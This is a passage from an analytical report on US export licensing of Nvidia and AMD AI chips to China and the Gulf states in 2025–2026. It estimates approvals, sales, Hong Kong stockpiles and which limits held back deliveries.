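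The supply test is stronger than the one in the January rule. BIS would have to certify that a licence wouldn't harm the availability of chips for Americans, "including all of the major subcomponents", and the text lists high-bandwidth memory as an example. This would close the largest gap in the diversion clause. BIS would also have to give Congress the analysis behind its certification, so outsiders could at least question the assumptions.

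FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, argues that American orders should come before Chinese ones. However, the certification doesn't set an order of priority. It leaves BIS to judge the effect on supply, and BIS faces much the same difficulty in establishing what factories would otherwise have made.

Two other clauses in Mast's version would have had a far more immediate effect. One would have cancelled all existing licences for these chips, including the 879,868 approved by May. The other would have required BIS to refuse new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The amendment set no deadline for the strategy, so the department could have kept the trade closed by not finishing it.

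The Senate version that Banks announced in July was closer to the January rule. It would require the Commerce Department to certify that exports wouldn't undermine American supply or divert global foundry capacity, and would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's was still stalled.

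On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill that would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling. The House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, said the bill would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips.

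The bill isn't yet law. Its ban on Blackwell chips would change little at first, because those chips exceed the January limits and already face a presumption of denial, but it would stop the administration from raising the limits to allow them. The bill would also create a new power to block H200 licences, but Nvidia has already stopped shipping that chip.

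## From 3.4 million chips requested to the number delivered

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published US licensing records for AI chips bound for China. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 by 11 May. Judging by its revenue, Nvidia had sold China about 90,000 to 120,000 H200s by late October, although it had several times as many available. Beijing's import limits held sales down for most of the year, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping to China.

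### What BIS approved

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it must show them to the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant congressional committee on request. The Office of Congressman Meeks explained this requirement when Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren asked for H200 records. The act also allows disclosure when secrecy would be against the national interest. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, relied on that provision to release an AI chip licence publicly. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes the release as the most detailed in the act's history.

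The records cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. BIS approved 21 applications, which were labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report. Subtracting AMD's four licences for 75,000 chips each from the approved total leaves 579,868 Nvidia chips. This agrees with the Washington Post's figure of "almost 580,000", quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

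The committee named four buyers that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and gave the total number of chips each was approved to buy from Nvidia and AMD combined. If each AMD licence covers one buyer, most of the split between the two suppliers can be worked out from these totals. Baidu's and BYD's totals are below 75,000, too small to include an AMD licence, so their approvals must be for Nvidia chips. Reuters reported in May that BIS had cleared Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200s. Alibaba's total is exactly 75,000, so an AMD licence would leave no room for H200s. Tencent could have at most one AMD licence.

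| Buyer | Approved | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 75,000 or 150,000 | 75,000 or none |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 75,000 | None |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | None |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | None |
| All others, including ByteDance | 607,868 | 307,868–382,868 | 225,000–300,000 |
| Total | 879,868 | 579,868 | 300,000 |

Reports conflict over whether BIS capped each customer at 75,000 or 100,000 chips. The records fit 75,000 better, because Alibaba's total and each of the four AMD licences are exactly that size, and Tencent's total is double that, at 150,000. Tencent's total exceeds either cap, so the limit probably applied to each licence or supplier, or to Tencent and its subsidiaries separately. The 100,000 figure may come from different licence terms.

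A cap of 75,000 is also consistent with the number of buyers. In May, Reuters reported that BIS had cleared about ten companies to buy H200s. If these included the four in the table, the other six would have averaged about 51,000 to 64,000 H200s each.

Approvals are easy to mistake for shipments. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire as saying that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" went to companies on the Pentagon's list. The four listed companies account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 30.9%, so his percentage describes approvals. Their share of deliveries could be quite different.

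### Why the totals are so high

Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent on 19 December 2025, according to J News Network. This was 11 days after Trump announced the policy and almost four weeks before BIS changed its rule. At $27,000 each, the chips would have cost $12 billion. By May BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, possibly half of them from AMD.

A company risks very little by requesting many chips, because its purchase order can be conditional on approval. If it expects BIS to cut its request, it also has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Licences generally last four years, so an application may cover several years of purchases.

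The total request looks inflated. At $27,000 per chip, 3.44 million chips would cost $93 billion, slightly more than Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Chinese companies could perhaps spend that much over several years, but they probably had no firm plans to buy so many ageing chips.

Adding up licences can also count the same demand twice. A buyer that doesn't know whether Nvidia or AMD will deliver first can get approval for both and use only one. Nvidia can seek licences for ten customers and serve only those that Beijing allows to import. This makes sense for each company, but the licences add up to more chips than the companies intend to trade.

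It is less clear how BIS reduced 3.4 million to 880,000, because sources differ on what the larger number covers. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), described it as the total requested in the same 21 applications. If so, BIS approved all of them but cut the quantities by about three-quarters. Reuters and J News Network instead describe it as everything companies requested during the period, which could include applications that BIS refused or hadn't yet decided. BIS said it had told Congress about rejections as well as approvals, so some refusals seem likely.

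Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took the ratio as a sign that BIS was being selective, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But if applicants asked for four times what they expected to get, approving a quarter of that would not restrict them. The number of chips each buyer could afford, install and import would be a better basis for judging BIS's decisions.

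Some of the approved quantity may also be unusable. Several Nvidia applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast described as fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found their offices empty. Yet every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as low. Mast's comments did not make clear whether BIS had approved sales to the two firms. If it had, those chips could not simply go to another buyer.

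### The sequence of shipments

The records end in May, so later deliveries have to come from company accounts, official testimony and anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Chinese customs tells agents that H200s cannot enter |
| 11 May | BIS records 879,868 approved chips and no shipments |
| 14 July | Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, tells Congress of "very few" shipments |
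| July | Beijing reportedly offers some companies limited import permits |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent reportedly have about 10,000 H200s each |
| 25 October | Nvidia ends a quarter with $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China |
| 6 November | Reuters reports about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong |
| 16 November | BIS files a rule on remote access to chips |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed Hoppers to China |
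| 19 November | The House committee publishes the licence records |

In January, BIS had only just changed its policy and had not yet granted Nvidia a licence, and Chinese customs was turning the H200 away. Action by only one government would not have let the chips through. BIS granted the first small licence in February, which left Chinese customs as the main obstacle for the chips under that licence.

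Some of the spring delay came from the American side. Nvidia said that the review and licensing process took more than half a year and that its approvals came with strict conditions. Licensed chips still had to pass through the United States for testing. But BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips by 11 May, and hardly any had shipped two months later. Testing might have slowed the first shipments, but it probably doesn't explain why the total was so small.

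Kessler told the committee in July that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents" had taken place (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). "Equivalents" presumably includes AMD's MI325X, so AMD had probably delivered little or nothing either. The article applies his estimate to Hong Kong as well as mainland China, which makes the large stock reported there in November harder to explain.

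### Beijing's partial opening

China's government began to relax its position in July. According to The Information, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, repeats this and adds that the total could be below 200,000.

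Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. Chinese chips could not yet match the H200 for training, particularly because developers rely on Nvidia's software. Importing chips only for training would therefore help Chinese AI companies where they most needed foreign chips, while keeping a large market for domestic chipmakers. It would also limit the damage if Washington cut off supplies again.

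The reported ceiling was about a third of the number of Nvidia chips BIS had licensed by May. The usable number could be lower, because a company needs permission from both governments. For example, there is no public record of an H200 licence for DeepSeek.

By August ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each. In November one of Reuters' sources said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about that many. Tencent's roughly 10,000 chips are 7% or 13% of its H200 approval, depending on whether it also has an AMD licence.

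Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. This comes to more than $100,000 per chip, including its share of the server, compared with a reported $27,000 in Nvidia's authorised sales. The price could have risen partly because some sellers were taking legal risks, but buyers wouldn't have paid it if they could easily have got licensed chips.

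ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with US export rules. The cards' combined list price exceeded $35 billion, enough to buy 1.3 million H200s at $27,000 each. Some of the cards may be for work that doesn't need an H200, and the orders may be inflated too. Still, the orders and the server prices together make it very unlikely that a lack of money or interest held back H200 sales.

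### How many chips Nvidia sold

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips under licence in the quarter to 25 October. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips, or 15% of its approved total in May, though the estimate depends heavily on the price.

| Average revenue per chip | Chips sold | Share of 579,868 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 | 21% |
| $27,000 | 89,000 | 15% |
| $33,750 | 71,000 | 12% |

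The lowest price allows for discounts to large customers. The highest adds the full 25% tariff to $27,000, in case Nvidia paid the tariff and included it in the price. The estimate also assumes all the revenue came from standalone H200s, but Nvidia's category, "licensed Hopper data centre products", could include H20s or combined Grace Hopper chips. A large number of H20s would raise the estimated number of chips, because H20s are much cheaper.

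The previous quarter's sales were at most about 33,000 H200s, and adding them gives an upper estimate of 122,000 at the reported price. The true number was probably closer to 90,000, because Kessler still called the quantity trivial less than two weeks before that quarter ended.

BIS may have licensed many more chips after 11 May, so sales by October could be less than 15% of the approvals then in force. On the day Kessler testified, Reuters reported, without giving quantities, that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to receive approval for Nvidia and AMD chips.

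Chips that were sold may not have reached the mainland. If "several" internet companies means four to six, they had about 40,000 to 60,000 H200s between them. That leaves at least 29,000 of the estimated 89,000 chips sold in the October quarter unaccounted for. Smaller companies may have received them, or buyers may have left them in Hong Kong. Reuters' information may also have been a few weeks old.

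| Stage | Chips | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by May | 3,444,160 | 100% |
| Approved by May, Nvidia and AMD | 879,868 | 25.5% |
| Approved by May, Nvidia only | 579,868 | 16.8% |
| Sold by Nvidia by 25 October | 89,000–122,000 | 2.6–3.5% |
| Obtained by four to six large companies | 40,000–60,000 | 1.2–1.7% |

The last two rows leave out AMD, which hasn't disclosed how many MI325Xs it has delivered. They also leave out smuggled H200s. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of them had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, and there is no reason to expect Nvidia's licensed sales to include them.

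### Who owns the chips in Hong Kong

Reuters based its estimate of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong on two unnamed sources. Its report doesn't identify the owners or the licences that allowed the chips to go there.

Chinese customers probably hadn't bought most of the 600,000 H200s. At $27,000 each, the chips would have brought Nvidia $16.2 billion, about five times the most it could have earned from licensed Hopper sales in the two quarters to October. Nvidia's total sales to mainland China and Hong Kong also look too small. Customers there provided about 9.5% of its revenue, according to Inquisitr. If quarterly revenue was around $100 billion, that share would have paid for about 350,000 H200s, even if those customers bought no graphics cards or other products.

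Nvidia itself could easily have owned the stock. The chips would have cost it $2.1 billion to $4.7 billion at the unit costs estimated earlier. It had $6.9 billion of finished goods in July, and the press reported in August that it had been left with about half a million H200s intended mainly for China. Server makers outside China may instead have bought the chips from Nvidia, planning to resell them. Nvidia might not count its sales to those server makers as sales to China.

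Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an H200 needs a licence to go to a Hong Kong warehouse just as it does to go to a data centre in Beijing. Nvidia's 579,868 approved chips are close to "about 600,000", and one explanation is that Nvidia shipped to Hong Kong nearly every chip BIS had approved and then waited for Chinese customs.

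The timing makes that hard to believe. If Kessler was right in July, almost all the chips must have arrived in the next 16 weeks, at more than 36,000 a week. They would also have had to pass through American testing. The 25% tariff would have cost about $1.2 billion if customs valued the chips at Nvidia's full cost, or $4 billion at the reported selling price. Nvidia would have taken a large risk by paying this before Beijing agreed to admit the chips.

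Nvidia's own description doesn't fit 600,000 chips either. A spokesperson said on 20 November that the company had made "limited shipments" under the H200 programme. The spokesperson may have meant only deliveries to customers, however, which would exclude stock that Nvidia still owned.

Kessler was counting shipments "against licenses", so he might have excluded chips that BIS let Nvidia store in Hong Kong under a separate authorisation, though there is no public evidence of one. Reuters' sources may instead have been describing all the H200s set aside for China, including some still in Taiwan or the United States.

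The best guess is that Nvidia owned most of the stock, but this is much less certain than the existence of a large surplus. The August report on Nvidia's inventory and the November report on Hong Kong both describe roughly half a million or more unsold chips. Export records for each licence would help settle where the chips were and who had shipped them. BIS would have to provide that information if Mast or Meeks asked.

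### Why the chips could not be used in Hong Kong

If Beijing won't admit an H200 to the mainland, the buyer's obvious alternative is to install it elsewhere. But BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Hong Kong is one of the few places where both governments might allow the chip, because Washington treats it as part of China but it lies outside mainland customs.

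Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity for 600,000 chips. An eight-chip H200 server uses up to about 10 kilowatts, so that many chips would need roughly 750 megawatts before cooling. A buyer would also have to find secure buildings and might need BIS's approval for the new site, because the original application had to describe security at the site where the chips would be installed.

A single batch of 10,000 chips would need about 13 megawatts, which is much more manageable. Power could therefore limit how much of the stock companies use in Hong Kong, but they could still use some of it. More electricity there would help only because Beijing was keeping the chips off the mainland, where the buyers have their main data centres.

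### The November rule and the end of shipments

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in foreign data centres. In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict this. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November.

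Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 758 H200s or 200 B300s. Chips in separate buildings count together if the sites are linked and work as one system.

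Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a company can't import chips for European customers and then freely rent them to Chinese ones. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now require licences too, except for qualifying companies based in the United States.

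The rule left Nvidia's H200 licences for China in place. It affects the chips stocked in Hong Kong mainly by making other destinations less useful. Nvidia could still sell them to customers in other countries, subject to the usual licensing rules, but a data centre in Malaysia could no longer take thousands of them to serve Alibaba or Tencent without a licence for that purpose. Chinese companies that lose rented computing power could also want H200s at home even more.

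The day after BIS filed the rule, Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping licensed Hoppers to China. Colette Kress said the company's sales forecast for the next quarter included no such sales, but didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The rule alone probably didn't cause the halt, since it concerns data centres in third countries and Nvidia's licences apparently remained valid.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Nvidia may have seen no point in sending more chips while Beijing was leaving so many outside the mainland. It was also under heavy political pressure. The United States is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia might have stopped legal sales to avoid more trouble in Congress.

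The administration did not publicly ask for the halt. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. Lawmakers in Congress were less satisfied. From 1 to 3 December they held private interviews about H200 and H20 shipments, and Meeks expected more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia's Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

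Huang's interview may not add much. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reports that the 253-page record contains 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know".

### Which limit mattered when

The table gives the most likely binding limit on H200 deliveries in each period.

| Period | Binding limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
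| December 2025 to January 2026 | US licensing, joined by Chinese customs in January | Nvidia had no licence, and customs turned H200s away |
| February to April | Beijing's import policy, with US licensing also slowing sales | The first licence was small, and Nvidia earned nothing from it at first |
| May to mid-July | Beijing's import policy | BIS had licensed about 580,000 Nvidia chips, but almost none had moved |
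| Mid-July to October | Beijing's import permits | Sales began after Beijing relaxed its policy, but a large stock remained |
| From mid-November | Nvidia's decision to stop | Nvidia had both chips and licences |

The judgment for July to October is less certain than it looks. If Beijing was willing to admit nearly 200,000 chips, sales of 89,000 to 122,000 fell short of that limit. Officials may have issued permits gradually or given some to companies without US licences, and testing and shipping could have delayed deliveries. These problems may have reduced the number of chips that arrived, but they don't explain why Beijing allowed so few.

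AMD probably hadn't sold enough MI325Xs in the United States to export all its licensed chips under the 50% cap. Chinese import policy may have stopped AMD's sales before the cap could limit them, but this is impossible to tell without delivery figures or a reliable estimate of AMD's stock.

Foundry capacity didn't limit deliveries in any of these periods, because so many H200s were unsold. It may still have affected Nvidia's longer-term plans, since the company reportedly moved capacity away from the H200 in March. But Beijing's refusal to admit the chips was itself a good reason to make fewer of them.

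If Beijing had opened its market fully in early November, before Nvidia stopped shipping, US licences would probably have become the next limit. Subtracting the estimated sales from the May total leaves about 460,000 to 490,000 chips that Nvidia could still deliver, fewer than the 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had already used up its licences on the chips in Hong Kong, those chips would only have needed to cross into the mainland and reach their approved buyers.

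## Approvals for the Gulf states and the queue for current chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia wanted American accelerators, and the Trump administration wanted to sell them, so customs did not block the chips as it did in China. US licensing was the main obstacle until late 2025, and unfinished data centres probably were in 2026, even though a chip shortage should have mattered more for the Gulf states than it did for the H200. They were asking for Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product that every large cloud company was also trying to buy.

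### What the governments and companies announced

When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, led by the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and American partners. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, would use GB300s, and OpenAI would be the main user.

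Press reports put the framework's ceiling at 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but neither government has published that number. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was to get about 20% of the chips, or about 100,000 a year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* cites reports of the same number for G42, Oracle or both.

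Saudi Arabia's plans were just as large. In November 2025 Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). Qatar followed a year later with a reported ceiling of 300,000 chips through 2028. iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026) found no confirmed sale under that ceiling.

### What BIS licensed

Microsoft was the first company to get a licence for the UAE from the Trump administration. It already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under earlier licences, according to Microsoft (2025), and in September 2025 BIS approved GB300s equivalent to 60,400 more. The A100 dates from 2020, so the number of GB300 chips is much smaller. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992 and each Blackwell chip in a GB300 has about 60,000, so the licence works out to around 5,000 Blackwell chips, or closer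 to 7,500 if the comparison uses 8-bit speed.

G42 waited longer. The Wall Street Journal reported that in July 2025 US officials were discussing whether to cut off its direct access to chips, and that the Commerce Department did not plan to approve chips for it. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* reports that BIS issued licences that autumn for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE, after months of negotiation and some pressure from Nvidia. If a GB300 costs $50,000 to $60,000, including its share of the server and network, each billion dollars buys 17,000 to 20,000 chips.

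On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, which most naturally means 35,000 each. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* attaches security and reporting requirements to the approvals. G42 planned to meet them with a compliance system it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

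The table compares these quantities with the electricity they would need. It uses TrendForce's estimate, reported by GDN Online, that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip.

| Plan or licence | Chips | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for the UAE, September 2025 | 5,000–7,500 | 10–15 MW |
| G42's licence, November 2025 | 35,000 | 68 MW |
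| Humain's licence, November 2025 | 35,000 | 68 MW |
| G42's reported share of the UAE ceiling, per year | 100,000 | 194 MW |
| Reported UAE ceiling, per year | 500,000 | 972 MW |
| Humain's planned purchases | 600,000 | 1,167 MW |

G42's licence covered only 7% of the UAE's yearly ceiling. The chips it allowed would have filled about a third of the 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE, which has room for roughly 100,000. If those buildings had opened under the 2025 rules, the licence could soon have become the binding limit, unless an American company brought in the rest under its own licence.

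### Licence-free access for the UAE

BIS removed that problem on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets advanced chips go without a licence to UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42, and the UAE operations of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Every user of the chips must be on the approved list, which suits a site where G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

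The rule has no yearly ceiling. BIS promises access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but it doesn't require exporters to certify that American orders come first, a condition it does impose on H200 exports to China. There will also be fewer licence figures for tracking exports to the UAE.

Politics clearly played a large part in the change. BIS credited the UAE with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the rule to the country's growing importance to US strategy on Iran. The headline of *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (Hindustan Times, 2026) more bluntly calls the chips a reward for backing the war.

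G42 and Core42 have this access only until 6 April 2027, unless BIS extends it. BIS expects them to become American companies by then or apply again, and G42 reportedly has a plan to become an American company. The rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs licences.

### Chips delivered and installed in 2026

The first Nvidia chips under the partnership had reached the UAE by early May 2026, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced the delivery. UAE Preferred's *UAE Receives First Shipment of US Advanced AI Chips* links the shipment to G42 and Stargate UAE but does not give the number of chips. SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026) reports that more chips were due over the following months.

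In August the Abu Dhabi firm Aleria said it had 28 racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems running in the UAE (CairoScene, *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*, 2026). At 72 accelerators per rack, that is 2,016 accelerators. The 16,000 chips in the headline are in the United States. If Aleria's claim is right, a fairly small Gulf buyer obtained some of the world's scarcest chips within months of their release.

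Stargate UAE was much further behind. The National (2025) reported that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, had promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, announced only in early December that it had finished the two buildings. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that they were just entering commissioning, the testing of power and cooling before normal operation. Khazna was also preparing to hand over a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, another emirate, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). The two sites together have room for about 150,000 GB300s.

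Epoch AI listed Stargate UAE's computing power as zero in November 2026. That is probably right, but the group had not observed it directly, because its latest satellite image was a year old. Where the chips delivered since May have gone is unclear, though G42 may have put them in its older data centres or in storage.

Saudi Arabia had made even less progress. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a plan to deploy about 27,000 accelerators and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the fourth quarter. Larger deployments would follow from mid-2027. The 27,000 accelerators are less than 5% of the 600,000 chips Humain had talked about a year earlier.

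The plan's 27,000 chips may not fit within Humain's licence, which covers the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. The planned 84 megawatts works out to 3.1 kilowatts per chip, well above a GB300's 1.9. The extra power could be for cooling or expansion, or Humain could be buying Rubins, each of which would count as more than one GB300 under the licence.

### How a seller divides scarce chips

When customers want more chips than Nvidia can make, some have to wait, and Nvidia doesn't publish its rules for deciding who. In February 2024 Jensen Huang told investors that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in sending them to a data centre that wasn't ready. Beyond that, Nvidia's incentives are the best guide to which customers it will supply first.

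Customers with standing orders have an advantage, because Nvidia bases its advance commitments for memory and capacity on what they say they will need. Reserving parts for a company that is still waiting for a licence is riskier, as Nvidia learned with the H20. So a buyer can lose its place in the queue if licensing is slow, and may still have to wait for chips after the licence arrives.

Prepayment reduces Nvidia's risk. Gulf companies with state backing can afford to prepay, but Microsoft and Amazon can too, so prepaying probably helps the Gulf companies compete more against smaller buyers than against large cloud providers.

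Deliveries also depend on whether the buyer has a building with power. Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips to sell this quarter. A cloud company with an empty, powered building wants all of them, and a Gulf company has paid for 35,000 but won't have a building for six months. Nvidia can send everything to the cloud company now and supply the Gulf company from later production. Nobody loses much, because the Gulf company would only have stored its chips in a warehouse. An outsider who sees that a licensed buyer has received no chips might blame a shortage, even though the lack of a building caused the delay.

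Members of Congress have pushed Nvidia to put American customers first, but the administration has treated Gulf sales as diplomacy. Nvidia also has reason to favour Gulf buyers because they are less likely than Google or Amazon to replace its chips with ones they design themselves. Huang promoted these sales personally until he resigned in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its existing Gulf contracts but announce fewer new ones.

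### The UAE ceiling and world output

Nvidia expected to make four to five million AI chips in 2025, of which about a fifth were Hoppers. That leaves 3.2 to 4 million Blackwells. Filling the UAE's yearly ceiling of 500,000 chips would have taken 13% to 16% of those Blackwells, a large share for one country.

Output was higher in 2026, though Nvidia hasn't published a number. Its data-centre revenue was about $89 billion in the quarter to July. At $50,000 to $60,000 per accelerator, that is 1.5 to 1.8 million chips a quarter, or six to seven million a year. The UAE ceiling would be 7% to 8% of that annual output. The estimate is rough because it treats all the revenue as coming from Blackwell systems.

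| Quantity | Share of 2025 Blackwell output | Share of estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| UAE ceiling, 500,000 a year | 13–16% | 7–8% |
| G42 and Humain licences, 70,000 | about 2% | about 1% |

Some American companies buy chips on a larger scale than the whole UAE framework. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, planned to add 660,000 accelerators in 2026 alone. At its estimated 2026 rate, Nvidia could make the 70,000 chips licensed for G42 and Humain in about four days. Other customers had presumably reserved that capacity, but a general shortage of GB300s poorly explains why such a small order was delayed by many months.

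### What held deliveries back

Until the autumn of 2025, licensing was the binding limit on chips going to G42, and more production would not have helped because the Commerce Department wasn't approving the sales. Earlier approval might not have added much computing power either, because workers only began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025 and G42 would have had to install the chips at other sites.

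Investment conditions may have contributed to the licensing delay. Under the May 2025 framework, Emirati companies were to invest more in American digital infrastructure, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). When the November licence came, Al Otaiba also pointed to his country's investments in US data centres and chip factories (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025). Neither text makes a licence depend on a particular payment. If BIS did hold back licences until the money was committed, the delay would look the same to outsiders as a slow security review.

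The cause of the wait from November 2025 to May 2026 is harder to identify because the public record isn't enough to separate several possible causes. The wait lasted about 24 weeks, close to the time needed to make an accelerator from a blank wafer, so Nvidia might have started new chips for G42 once the licence was granted. But Nvidia was already producing GB300s in large numbers and could have redirected some. Other possible causes are the security conditions G42 had to meet, its unfinished building, and a war that included a strike on Dubai in March.

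Construction was almost certainly the binding limit at Stargate UAE for the rest of 2026. G42 no longer needed a licence after July and chips had begun to arrive, but the buildings weren't ready until December. If Nvidia had offered 100,000 extra GB300s in August, G42 could not have run them there.

The war may have slowed the building work. In September the UAE was reportedly replacing the single large campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target (Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). A month later Nvidia said that its plans for the region had not changed (Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). But the war can't explain all of the delay. Epoch AI describes the Ajman site as more than a year late, so it had missed its original date before the March strike.

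Microsoft's case is less clear, because it already had working data centres in the UAE and described its challenge there as keeping up with demand. It might well have installed more GB300s if it could have got them. Without delivery dates and quantities, there is no way to tell whether chips, buildings or the size of its licence held it back. The same goes for Humain in 2026.

Electricity will matter more as the sites grow. Using the full ceiling would require nearly another gigawatt of power for servers every year, and the whole campus could eventually need power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Epoch AI doesn't expect Stargate UAE to reach one gigawatt until about January 2028.

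Chip supply could still become the limit before then. Khazna finished the first two buildings about 17 weeks before G42's licence-free access is due to expire. Filling them with 100,000 new GB300s in that time would take 4% to 5% of Nvidia's estimated output, and Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. Chips that have arrived since May would reduce the number needed, but G42 hasn't disclosed how many it has.

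## What approvals could add to China's computing power

On paper, the H200s Nvidia sold to China by late October 2026 had about as much computing power as Chinese chipmakers produce in four to six weeks. Delivering every chip BIS had approved by May would have added the equivalent of nearly a year of Chinese production. China makes few accelerators mainly because its factories can't produce much HBM. Huawei, its largest accelerator designer, has relied partly on foreign memory bought before the United States banned the sale, and that stock will probably run out in 2026.

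### How many chips Huawei makes

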